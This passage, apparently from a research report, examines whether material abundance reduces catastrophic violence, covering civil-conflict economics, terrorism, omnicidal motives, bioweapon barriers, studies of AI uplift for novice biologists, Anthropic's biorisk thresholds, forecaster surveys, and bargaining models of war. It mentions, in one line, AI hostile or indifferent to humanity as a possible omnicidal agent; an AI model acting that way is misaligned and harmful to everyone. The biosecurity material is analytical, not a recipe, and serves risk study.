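Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that lower growth still led to more conflict when they used the amount of rain instead of the change in it, with a p-value of 0.053. They added that rainfall had stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so the newer years couldn't test their claim about income. This is a fair defence of the idea, but the figure of 12 points still looks fragile. Newer versions of the conflict and rainfall data differ noticeably from those the original study used, and Miguel and Satyanath think such differences matter more than how one measures rain. Christian and Barrett (2024), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, warn that in this type of study, two things that rise and fall in cycles can appear related over a short period when they aren't.

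### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Changes in world prices provide better evidence, because they make some places richer and others poorer within the same country. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) distinguishes two ways extra income can affect fighting. Higher wages make people less willing to give up work to fight (the opportunity cost effect), while more wealth makes fighting more profitable because there is more to steal (the rapacity effect).

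In *Resource Curse in Reverse*, Dube and Vargas observed the two effects separately in Colombia, which had a long civil war and exported both coffee and oil. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow. They report that its world price fell by 73 per cent between 1998 and 2003, after Brazil and Vietnam greatly increased production. Wages fell in the Colombian municipalities that grew more coffee, and violence rose more there than elsewhere. Oil takes little labour to extract, and much of the income goes to governments. They found that when the oil price rose, municipal revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. Extra income could therefore reduce fighting if it came as wages, or increase it if armed groups could take it. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other sectors.

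The pattern also appears outside Colombia, though less clearly. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) gathered 46 natural experiments and combined the results of the 37 that could be pooled. Commodity price changes had no overall effect on conflict. But conflict fell when farm prices rose, and it increased with higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand and carry away, such as river diamonds. The average estimate for crops implies that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee areas of Colombia and Peru by 55 per cent.

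The farm result is weaker and no longer statistically significant if one allows the true effect to differ between studies. In one of the studies, higher banana prices made conflict worse where bananas grew on large plantations, but not where small farms using more labour were the norm. So how people produce a good, and who gets the money, may matter more than what the good is, which would help explain why the effect varies.

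Most of these studies concern conflict of any size, and the one that tested the wage explanation on the outbreak of full-scale civil wars found little evidence for it. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that this result was due to the study's method. The study weighted each crop's price by its recent share of the country's exports. A country approaching war may produce and export less, which changes the weights even if prices stay the same. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and looked at 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007. With fixed weights, a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent. With shifting weights, the effect was no longer statistically significant. His reason for fixing the weights is good, but the finding deserves some caution because it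 depends on that choice.

Colombia's coffee crisis is evidence that abundance does not automatically bring peace, because abundance caused the crisis. A larger world supply made coffee cheaper for drinkers, but Colombian growers lost their income. Any technology that makes a product plentiful can do the same to the people who make a living from it.

Later, abundance might resemble oil wealth. If machines produce most goods with very few workers, production would create great wealth but few wages for a rebel to give up. Governments could share out the proceeds, but a payment that people receive whether or not they join a militia doesn't discourage them from joining. It could discourage fighting if rebels expected to lose it, and Drexler's argument about a secure share of future wealth depends on that expectation. Plentiful goods would also be cheap, so people would have little reason to fight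 over them. They would be more tempted to seize whatever remained scarce, such as the factories, the land or the government that distributes the proceeds.

### Poverty and terrorism

The link with income is much weaker for terrorism than for civil war. After the attacks of September 2001, many politicians and academics called for more aid to poor countries as a way to end terrorism. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) examined whether poor or badly educated people were more likely to support terrorism or take part in it. In opinion polls in the West Bank and Gaza, better-off and better-educated people were no less likely to support attacks on Israeli targets. In Lebanon, people who lived above the poverty line or had at least a secondary education were more likely to take part in Hezbollah's militant activities. The Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in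 the West Bank in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations.

Krueger and Malečková found little reason to expect that reducing poverty would do much to reduce international terrorism. Amodei's objection about educated attackers also applies to their evidence about who takes part, since organisations can turn away volunteers who seem useless. The objection doesn't apply to the polls, because no recruiter chose the respondents. But supporting an attack is very different from carrying one out, and comparing people within one society can't show whether that society would produce fewer terrorists if it were richer.

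*The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2016) compared countries and found that attacks were concentrated in those with middle incomes. A linear test can miss this pattern completely, because terrorism rises with income among poorer countries and falls among richer ones. *The Nonlinear Relationship between Terrorism and Poverty* (Enders and Hoover, 2012) allowed for a curve and found that poverty had a very strong influence on domestic terrorism. One explanation for the peak is that the poorest countries have few targets, while the early stages of development unsettle people and make it easier for those with a grievance to organise.

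If so, a poor country could have more terrorism for a while as it grew richer. Enders and colleagues report that the peak in terrorism moved towards poorer countries after the early 1990s, as religious fundamentalist and nationalist groups became more influential. *Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism* finds that rich countries have less domestic terrorism on the whole, but remain vulnerable if they discriminate against minorities.

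Disappointment may be a stronger motive for violence than poverty. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog's *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) examines violent Islamists from Muslim countries. Among those who had been to university and whose subject was known, more than two in five had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Gambetta and Hertog attribute this partly to a lack of suitable jobs for the ambitious engineers these countries trained. The excess was much smaller in Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good work. But they also found many engineers among right-wing extremists in richer countries and few among left-wing ones, and they think a liking for order and clear answers is part of the reason. More good jobs would address the disappointment but would not change that preference. Even a very rich economy could have too few respected positions for the people trained to fill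 them.

### People who want everyone dead

Terrorists and rebels usually want something from the people who survive, such as a state of their own or a change of policy, but someone who wants to end humanity does not. The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to work out who such people might be. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres asks readers to choose between two worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen can get many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can get it. The first world could still be safer, because Torres specifies that all its citizens are peaceful.

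*Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, another of Torres's essays, suggests at least four kinds of agent that might want to kill off our species or permanently disable civilization. One is artificial intelligence, which might be hostile to people or merely indifferent to them. Torres's work on the subject describes several human types:

- Apocalyptic believers expect a better world to follow the destruction of this one. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example.
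- Some radical environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without people. A tiny group called the Gaia Liberation Front advocated human extinction and discussed engineered viruses as a means.
- Some people might conclude on moral grounds that life contains too much suffering and that ending it would be a kindness.
- Others have private reasons. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters, wrote in his journal that he wanted to wipe out mankind.

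Higher incomes would do little to weaken most of these motives. Harris grew up in a comfortable American suburb, and believers who are waiting for the end of the world aren't motivated by low pay. Abundance might weaken the moral case for ending life if it greatly reduced suffering. Clean technology might calm some environmentalists, though others would see a richer humanity as an even bigger threat to nature. All of this is conjecture, because the known cases are too few and too different to compare statistically.

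The studies of war and terrorism can't settle the matter, since they measure common kinds of violence. Suppose a country has 1,000 potential killers, of whom 900 want money and 100 are driven by hatred. If prosperity satisfied all 900, researchers would find that violence had fallen by 90 per cent but learn nothing about the other 100. Surveys can't easily find such people either. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilization, a poll of 10,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and that person might not answer honestly.

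The most destructive people probably also differ from the average rebel. Anyone who fights for land, wages or oil needs a world in which to enjoy them. An extortionist might threaten to release a plague, but would gain nothing from one that killed everybody. So the more completely an act would destroy the world, the less likely it is that someone wants to commit it because they are short of money. Material plenty could still reduce the number of such people indirectly. If there were fewer civil wars, fewer people would be brutalised or bereaved, and some of them might otherwise have come to hate humanity, though nobody has measured how many.

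People who don't want to destroy the world might still do it. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) discusses a rival approach from Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse. Kemp supposes that a global catastrophe has happened and asks who would be most responsible. His "Agents of Doom" are mainly powerful institutions, such as armed forces and large companies, that create dangers in pursuit of power or profit. Torres thinks research on global risk needs both approaches. These institutions are already among the richest in the world, and their wealth hasn't stopped them from competing.

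## Biology as a test of cheaper means of mass killing

Someone who wanted to kill millions of people without an army would need a weapon that is cheap to make and does most of the killing by itself. An infectious germ comes closest, because it multiplies and spreads on its own. If technology is giving many people the means of mass destruction, biology should be one of the first places where this is visible. The basic tools of biology have become far cheaper within a generation, but terrorists have killed only a handful of people with germs.

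### What has become cheap and what has stayed hard

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading one human genome cost about 95 million dollars in 2001 and about 500 dollars in 2022, a fall by a factor of nearly 200,000. The price of writing DNA has fallen less. In the early 2000s companies charged several thousand dollars for a made-to-order gene of 1,000 letters, and by the late 2010s they charged less than 100 dollars.

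The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that materials and information were never the main obstacle. She studied past weapons programmes, most of them run by governments. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people for decades, and Iraq spent years on a programme that produced only crude weapons. She blames shortages of tacit knowledge and good organisation, which money doesn't easily fix. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people pick up by doing a job and find hard to write down. Organisation matters because specialists in different fields have to work side by side and solve problems together. Secrecy makes this harder, and terrorists have to hide even more than governments do. If she is right, cheap DNA doesn't remove the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

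Jia, Bostock, Mak et al. (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that working out why an experiment has failed in a new way takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone.

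They are right that inexperience is not a single barrier, but their numbers also raise a difficulty for their argument. If so many people already have the necessary skills and none has deliberately started a deadly epidemic, then either those skills are not enough or hardly anyone who has them wants to start one. The second explanation is Amodei's point that ability and motive rarely go together, and it would not be reassuring if a machine could give everyone else the same skills.

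### A rich cult and a skilled insider

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including science graduates, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known outside a government. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult released biological agents several times in and around Tokyo, but investigators have never linked a death to these attempts. The cult did far more harm with chemical weapons. Its deadly sarin attack on the Tokyo subway injured more than 5,500 people, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

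The fullest account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). It draws on long interviews with important members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, presented the first edition, he contrasted the cult's biological and chemical programmes, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

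Aum's failure fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument well. The cult could buy equipment and its members were willing, but they lacked experience, which money and zeal did not provide. Aum is only one group, though, and it was working more than thirty years ago. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter it. A similar group with better biologists might have kept trying until it succeeded.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later judged that the scientific evidence against him was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the decades of experience and well-equipped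 laboratory that Aum's biologists lacked, and he needed hardly any money.

Yet Ivins killed only five people. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and letters reach few people. Investigators also suspected that he wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine he had worked on, which wouldn't have required many deaths. He had the skill that Aum lacked, but may not have shared its aim of mass killing.

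Bleek counts these as the only two known attempts by anyone outside a government to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum's attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared had happened by the time the review appeared, about 25 years after the attack.

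### Can AI supply the missing skill?

AI might change this by giving a beginner the advice that an experienced colleague would give. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that real "uplift" occurs only when AI makes an untrained person competent in practice.

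Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to a group with the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

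The participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks modelled on the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though this too fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps in the work, and 21 of them had a higher completion rate in the AI group. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers afterwards combined all the results in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure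 lay between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is much better evidence that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to them failed. The trial also spared participants some difficulties, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but a determined attacker could practise for much longer than eight weeks.

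The same sort of help looks far more powerful on biological problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet. An obvious explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is that text can't teach people to use their hands. Participants in that trial seemed to agree, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

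Poor manual skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One of the tasks began with a planning problem that could be solved entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 members of the group had solved it, but only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. The AI had often given bad advice that the beginners couldn't recognise as bad.

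The higher figure may overstate the beginners' ability, because the 29 who planned correctly were perhaps also the most capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the rest might have failed even with a sound plan. Still, bad advice is easier for AI companies to fix than a lack of manual skill, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with those models.

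### What a developer reports about stronger models

Without a new trial, the main evidence about stronger models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's tests have pointed towards greater risk over time. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that the company ran a small laboratory experiment in 2024 and found no evidence that its Claude model helped. In a later test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then introduced stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

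Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. That September it reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It expected the weaker Sonnet 5 to give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

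These are a company's judgements about its own products, and "could meaningfully help" is not an estimate of how many beginners would succeed. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times in September that models such as Claude had a "relatively limited" net effect on present biological risk, according to the Greek news site Enikos.gr. He added that this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research.

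Anthropic also said that month that it had blocked several attempts this year to use its models for research that might contribute to biological weapons. Último Segundo describes the users as scientists, and Enikos.gr reports that some requests seem to have come from state laboratories. If so, the people closest to getting dangerous help from AI already have training and equipment. That would be a reason to worry about governments, but it wouldn't yet show that the means of mass killing have spread to ordinary people.

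### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) report a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' median answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

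| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row combine measures to stop users from bypassing an AI model's refusals with a law that requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Governments have begun to take similar steps. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* noted in November 2026, and Britain is putting 100 million pounds into a laboratory that will study how to keep AI from helping weapon makers, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

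The individual figures deserve little trust. Oddly, a high test score worried the experts slightly more than the prospect of half of all non-experts being able to make a dangerous virus. Most participants also thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk then rose to 1.5 per cent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, while the laboratory trial's results were still secret, the respondents' median estimate of the risk of a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the panel was different and the definition now included outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Still, o3's score was public by then, and it seems to have alarmed people less than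 the first panel had expected.

The second panel's median forecast for the trial was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median forecast for an outbreak to 0.2 per cent. People who study this subject had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work.

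Parry and colleagues also asked which results from a future trial would change the forecasters' minds. If a trial showed that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7 per cent, about twice as high as before. A fivefold rise in the success rate would only double the estimate, partly because skill is one constraint among several and partly because the question also covered laboratory accidents.

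*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only lone attackers and leaves out accidents. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Bostrom's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 1.2 billion deaths, and none of these forecasts gives the probability of an event that large.

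### How many people can a civilization trust?

John Sotos, a physician, goes straight to the largest scale. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilization can last when many of its members are able to end it. His model has only two quantities. *E* is the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The first use ends everything. The probability that civilization survives for *y* years is then

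(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*),

because each of the *E* parties has to refrain in each of the *y* years. When *P* is small, *E* × *P* is simply the hazard rate, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. Multiplying the number of able people by ten cuts the median to a tenth.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high biotechnology might push it, he counted the authors of scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. With his formula, the median survival times are:

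| Number able to end civilization | Each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so per year | Each has a 1 in a billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 690 years |

The bottom row comes from Sotos's scenario of medical abundance, in which staff at 200,000 hospitals write a genetic treatment for each cancer patient and deliver it with a modified virus. Perhaps a million people would then engineer viruses every working day. To keep the chance of disaster over ten years to 1 per cent, each person's chance of misusing the skill would have to be less than one in a billion per year. Given human nature, Sotos doubts this is possible.

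He gives everyone the same *P*, and says this makes his results a best case for any given average, since a single person who is certain to act would end civilization at once. That is true if we know the average, but if we are unsure of it, the long-run odds of survival can be much better than the formula implies. With 10,000 people able to end civilization and a *P* of one in 10 million, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If *P* is instead equally likely to be two in 10 million or practically zero, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is about one in two.

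The weakest assumption is that anyone with the skill has a weapon that never fails. Sotos says that *E* should include only people who can both make a civilization-ending weapon and deliver it. No author on his list is known to be able to do both, and he admits that far fewer people engineer organisms. He regards the authors as a pool of talent and thinks a few inventions could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. He may be right, but Aum failed with every germ it tried, and the anthrax letters killed five people. If only one attempt in a thousand ended civilization, the median for 180,000 people would rise from 39 years to about 39,000.

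Sotos describes an earlier model by Joshua Cooper that allows for partial damage. Cooper assumed that each of 10 billion people had a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half of humanity. Attacks would begin at a rate of about 1,000 a year. Each one would halve the number of potential attackers, so only about ten would happen in the first year. Those ten would leave about 10 million people alive, and civilization would surely collapse. But Cooper found that extinction took 8,000 years on average, because as the population shrinks further, attacks become rare enough for it to recover between them.

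Neither model accounts for survivors learning from an attack. If an engineered plague killed even a million people, governments would surely restrict laboratories, watch the people who work in them and spend heavily on vaccines, which would change both *E* and *P*. Sotos leaves out such near misses. Their lessons would give no protection if the first successful attack were also the worst possible, but every biological attack by terrorists so far has been small or a failure.

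## Whether abundance makes rival states less willing to fight

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, so a war between two of them could become a global catastrophe without any new invention. Unlike people who want everyone dead, governments nearly always want things they can enjoy only if they survive. So if abundance can remove anyone's motive for catastrophic violence, it is most likely to remove theirs.

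### Dividing a thousandfold gain

In a 2018 talk and an August 2024 essay, Drexler illustrates his argument about abundance with two parties who own everything between them. One party's share can grow only if the other's shrinks, but he thinks a bigger share matters less to a party that is about to become enormously rich anyway.

He measures this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from 100,000 to 200,000 dollars is as good as going from 100 million to 200 million. Suppose A and B start with 1 unit split equally, and set the value of each half at zero. The value of any other holding is then the natural logarithm of how many times larger it is. If the total grows to 1,000 units and they share it equally, each has 1,000 times as much as before, which is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.91. If A takes 90 per cent, it has 1,800 times as much, which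 is worth ln 1,800, or about 7.50.

A successful grab therefore adds only 0.59 to the 6.91 that A could have had peacefully. Suppose that a failed grab starts a conflict that wipes out the whole expansion and puts A back where it started. If *q* is the chance of failure, the grab pays only when

(1 − *q*) × 7.50 > 6.91,

which means that *q* must be below about 8 per cent. Few governments could be so sure of winning.

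| Growth of the total | Value of an equal share | Value of a 90 per cent share | A grab pays if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 100% |
| By half | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Tenfold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |
| Millionfold | 13.82 | 14.40 | 4% |

The victim's position changes too. If the total grows by half and A takes 90 per cent, B ends up with 70 per cent less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes the same share, B still ends up with 200 times what it started with.

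But the gain from grabbing is 0.59 in every row, because 90 per cent is always 1.8 times as much as 50 per cent. With logarithmic utility, abundance can therefore deter A only by giving it more to lose, and how much more depends on what happens after a failed grab. If failure left A with a tenth of the new total, the threshold would be 27 per cent in every row, and abundance would make no difference. So the argument holds only if fighting would prevent or destroy the growth. A nuclear war would do that, but a short war over a border province might not.

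In a note to his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that plain logarithmic utility doesn't capture what he means. He gives the example of someone living on $100,000 a year. Most people in that position would care far more about doubling their income than about whether a windfall brought them $100 million or $200 million a year, though the two differences are equal under logarithmic utility. He says the outcomes' value depends on how they look from the decision-maker's current position.

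Under a formula closer to this intuition, each doubling of wealth is worth half as much as the one before. A thousandfold expansion then makes the gain from grabbing a thousand times smaller, and grabbing is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 2,200. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value. Drexler's example is about personal spending, and extra wealth probably loses its value more slowly for a defence ministry than for a household.

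The speed of growth also matters. Drexler gives the usual growth of the world economy as about 3.5 per cent a year, so it takes 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. A government that plans a decade ahead is therefore in the second row of the table, where a grab can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Drexler accepts that a series of small decisions isn't the same as one decision about an enormous change. His argument holds only if the expansion arrives within the period that leaders plan for and they believe beforehand that it will.

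In 2018 he thought they couldn't, because the technologies that officials found credible didn't overlap with those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats work out agreements in advance, using milder assumptions such as very cheap solar power. Governments could adopt these agreements once events had discredited their existing policies. He expects a quarrel over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to governments that all knew such wealth was coming.

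### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Only one country can have the largest economy, however much they all grow. Drexler suggests that rank would matter less if everyone were rich. For example, today's billionaires might build starships, while the poorest people would own only orbital spacecraft. People who mind being last would still be dissatisfied, even though they were no longer poor. Drexler accepts that a desire for power over others is harder to deal with.

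Military strength is the positional good that matters most for catastrophic risk. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how its forces compare with the enemy's. If rival states A and B both get a thousand times as many missiles, neither gains an advantage, but a war between them could be far worse. If A has 90 per cent of all resources and B has the rest, A can outspend B nine to one however large the total is, which gives B good reason to be afraid. A state might therefore want a larger share for safety even if its citizens had everything they could use.

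Drexler hopes that technology can solve the security dilemma, in which weapons that one state buys for its defence look threatening to another, which then buys more of its own. Weapons that could only defend would end this cycle. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he goes further and claims that a state could be secure even beside a much richer one, but he leaves the argument for this to other work. This matters because, without such defences, even a generous division of goods could leave the weaker state unable to protect itself from the stronger one.

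### Why states fight when a deal would be better

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight when war is costly and both should do better by agreeing to its likely result in advance. Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars, and each can pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

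In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, measured relative to the prize, so the effect of abundance depends on whether it raises the costs of war or the value of the prize. If the prize is a fishing ground still worth 100 dollars, but both countries now have so much to lose that a war would cost each of them 60, fighting would leave each side 10 dollars worse off, on average, than giving up the fish. If the prize is instead control of the growing economy, and its value rises to 100,000 dollars while a war still costs each side only 20, the bargaining range is just 40 dollars out of 100,000.

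These calculations assume that states care only about the average result. A state that prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of all or nothing will accept a wider range of deals, and logarithmic utility implies a strong preference of this kind, so the two arguments partly support each other. But on Fearon's assumptions, some acceptable deal exists even in a poor world. He argues that states go to war because something stops them from finding that deal or keeping to it, and he considers three obstacles.

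One reason states go to war is private information. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies. It couldn't just announce how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

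Abundance can make this sort of mistake less dangerous. If two states are each sure of winning the 100 dollars and war costs each of them 20, each expects 80 from fighting and no split can satisfy both. If war costs each of them 60, each expects only 40, and they can agree on an even split although at least one of them is badly wrong. Fearon also models a state that makes a single demand without knowing how much war would cost its rival. If its own costs are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. If they are high enough, it may do best to demand only what the rival is sure to accept. However, rapid technological change can make it harder to judge who would win.

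Fearon is less convinced that indivisible prizes keep states from reaching a settlement. States can take turns, link one dispute to another or pay for what they want, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Richer states can offer more. But nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it, so a rich government may find that no other government dares to sell it a province. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem. Two rivals could draw lots for a throne, for example, but nothing would oblige the loser to accept the result.

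Commitment is the obstacle that plenty does least to remove. Suppose that A is getting stronger. Both states know it and neither has any secrets. Fearon shows that B will attack now if

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is A's chance of winning this year, *p*<sub>2</sub> is its chance from next year on, *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war measured in years' worth of the prize, and *δ* is how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now.

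For example, suppose the prize yields 100 dollars a year for ever and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 dollars. B has an even chance of winning a war now but only a 10 per cent chance from next year, and war would cost it 100 dollars. Attacking now is worth 500 dollars minus the cost of war, or 400 dollars. If B waits, a war next year would be worth 100 dollars minus the same cost, or nothing, so A will have no reason to give B anything from then on. The most A can offer B for holding back is this year's 100 dollars, which is less than 400, so B attacks.

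Both would have preferred a permanent even split, worth 500 dollars to each. A would promise this today, but B knows that A will be able to break the promise next year at no cost. Multiplying the prize and the cost of war by a thousand does not change the outcome, because 400,000 dollars is still more than 100,000.

Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of their Austrian ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

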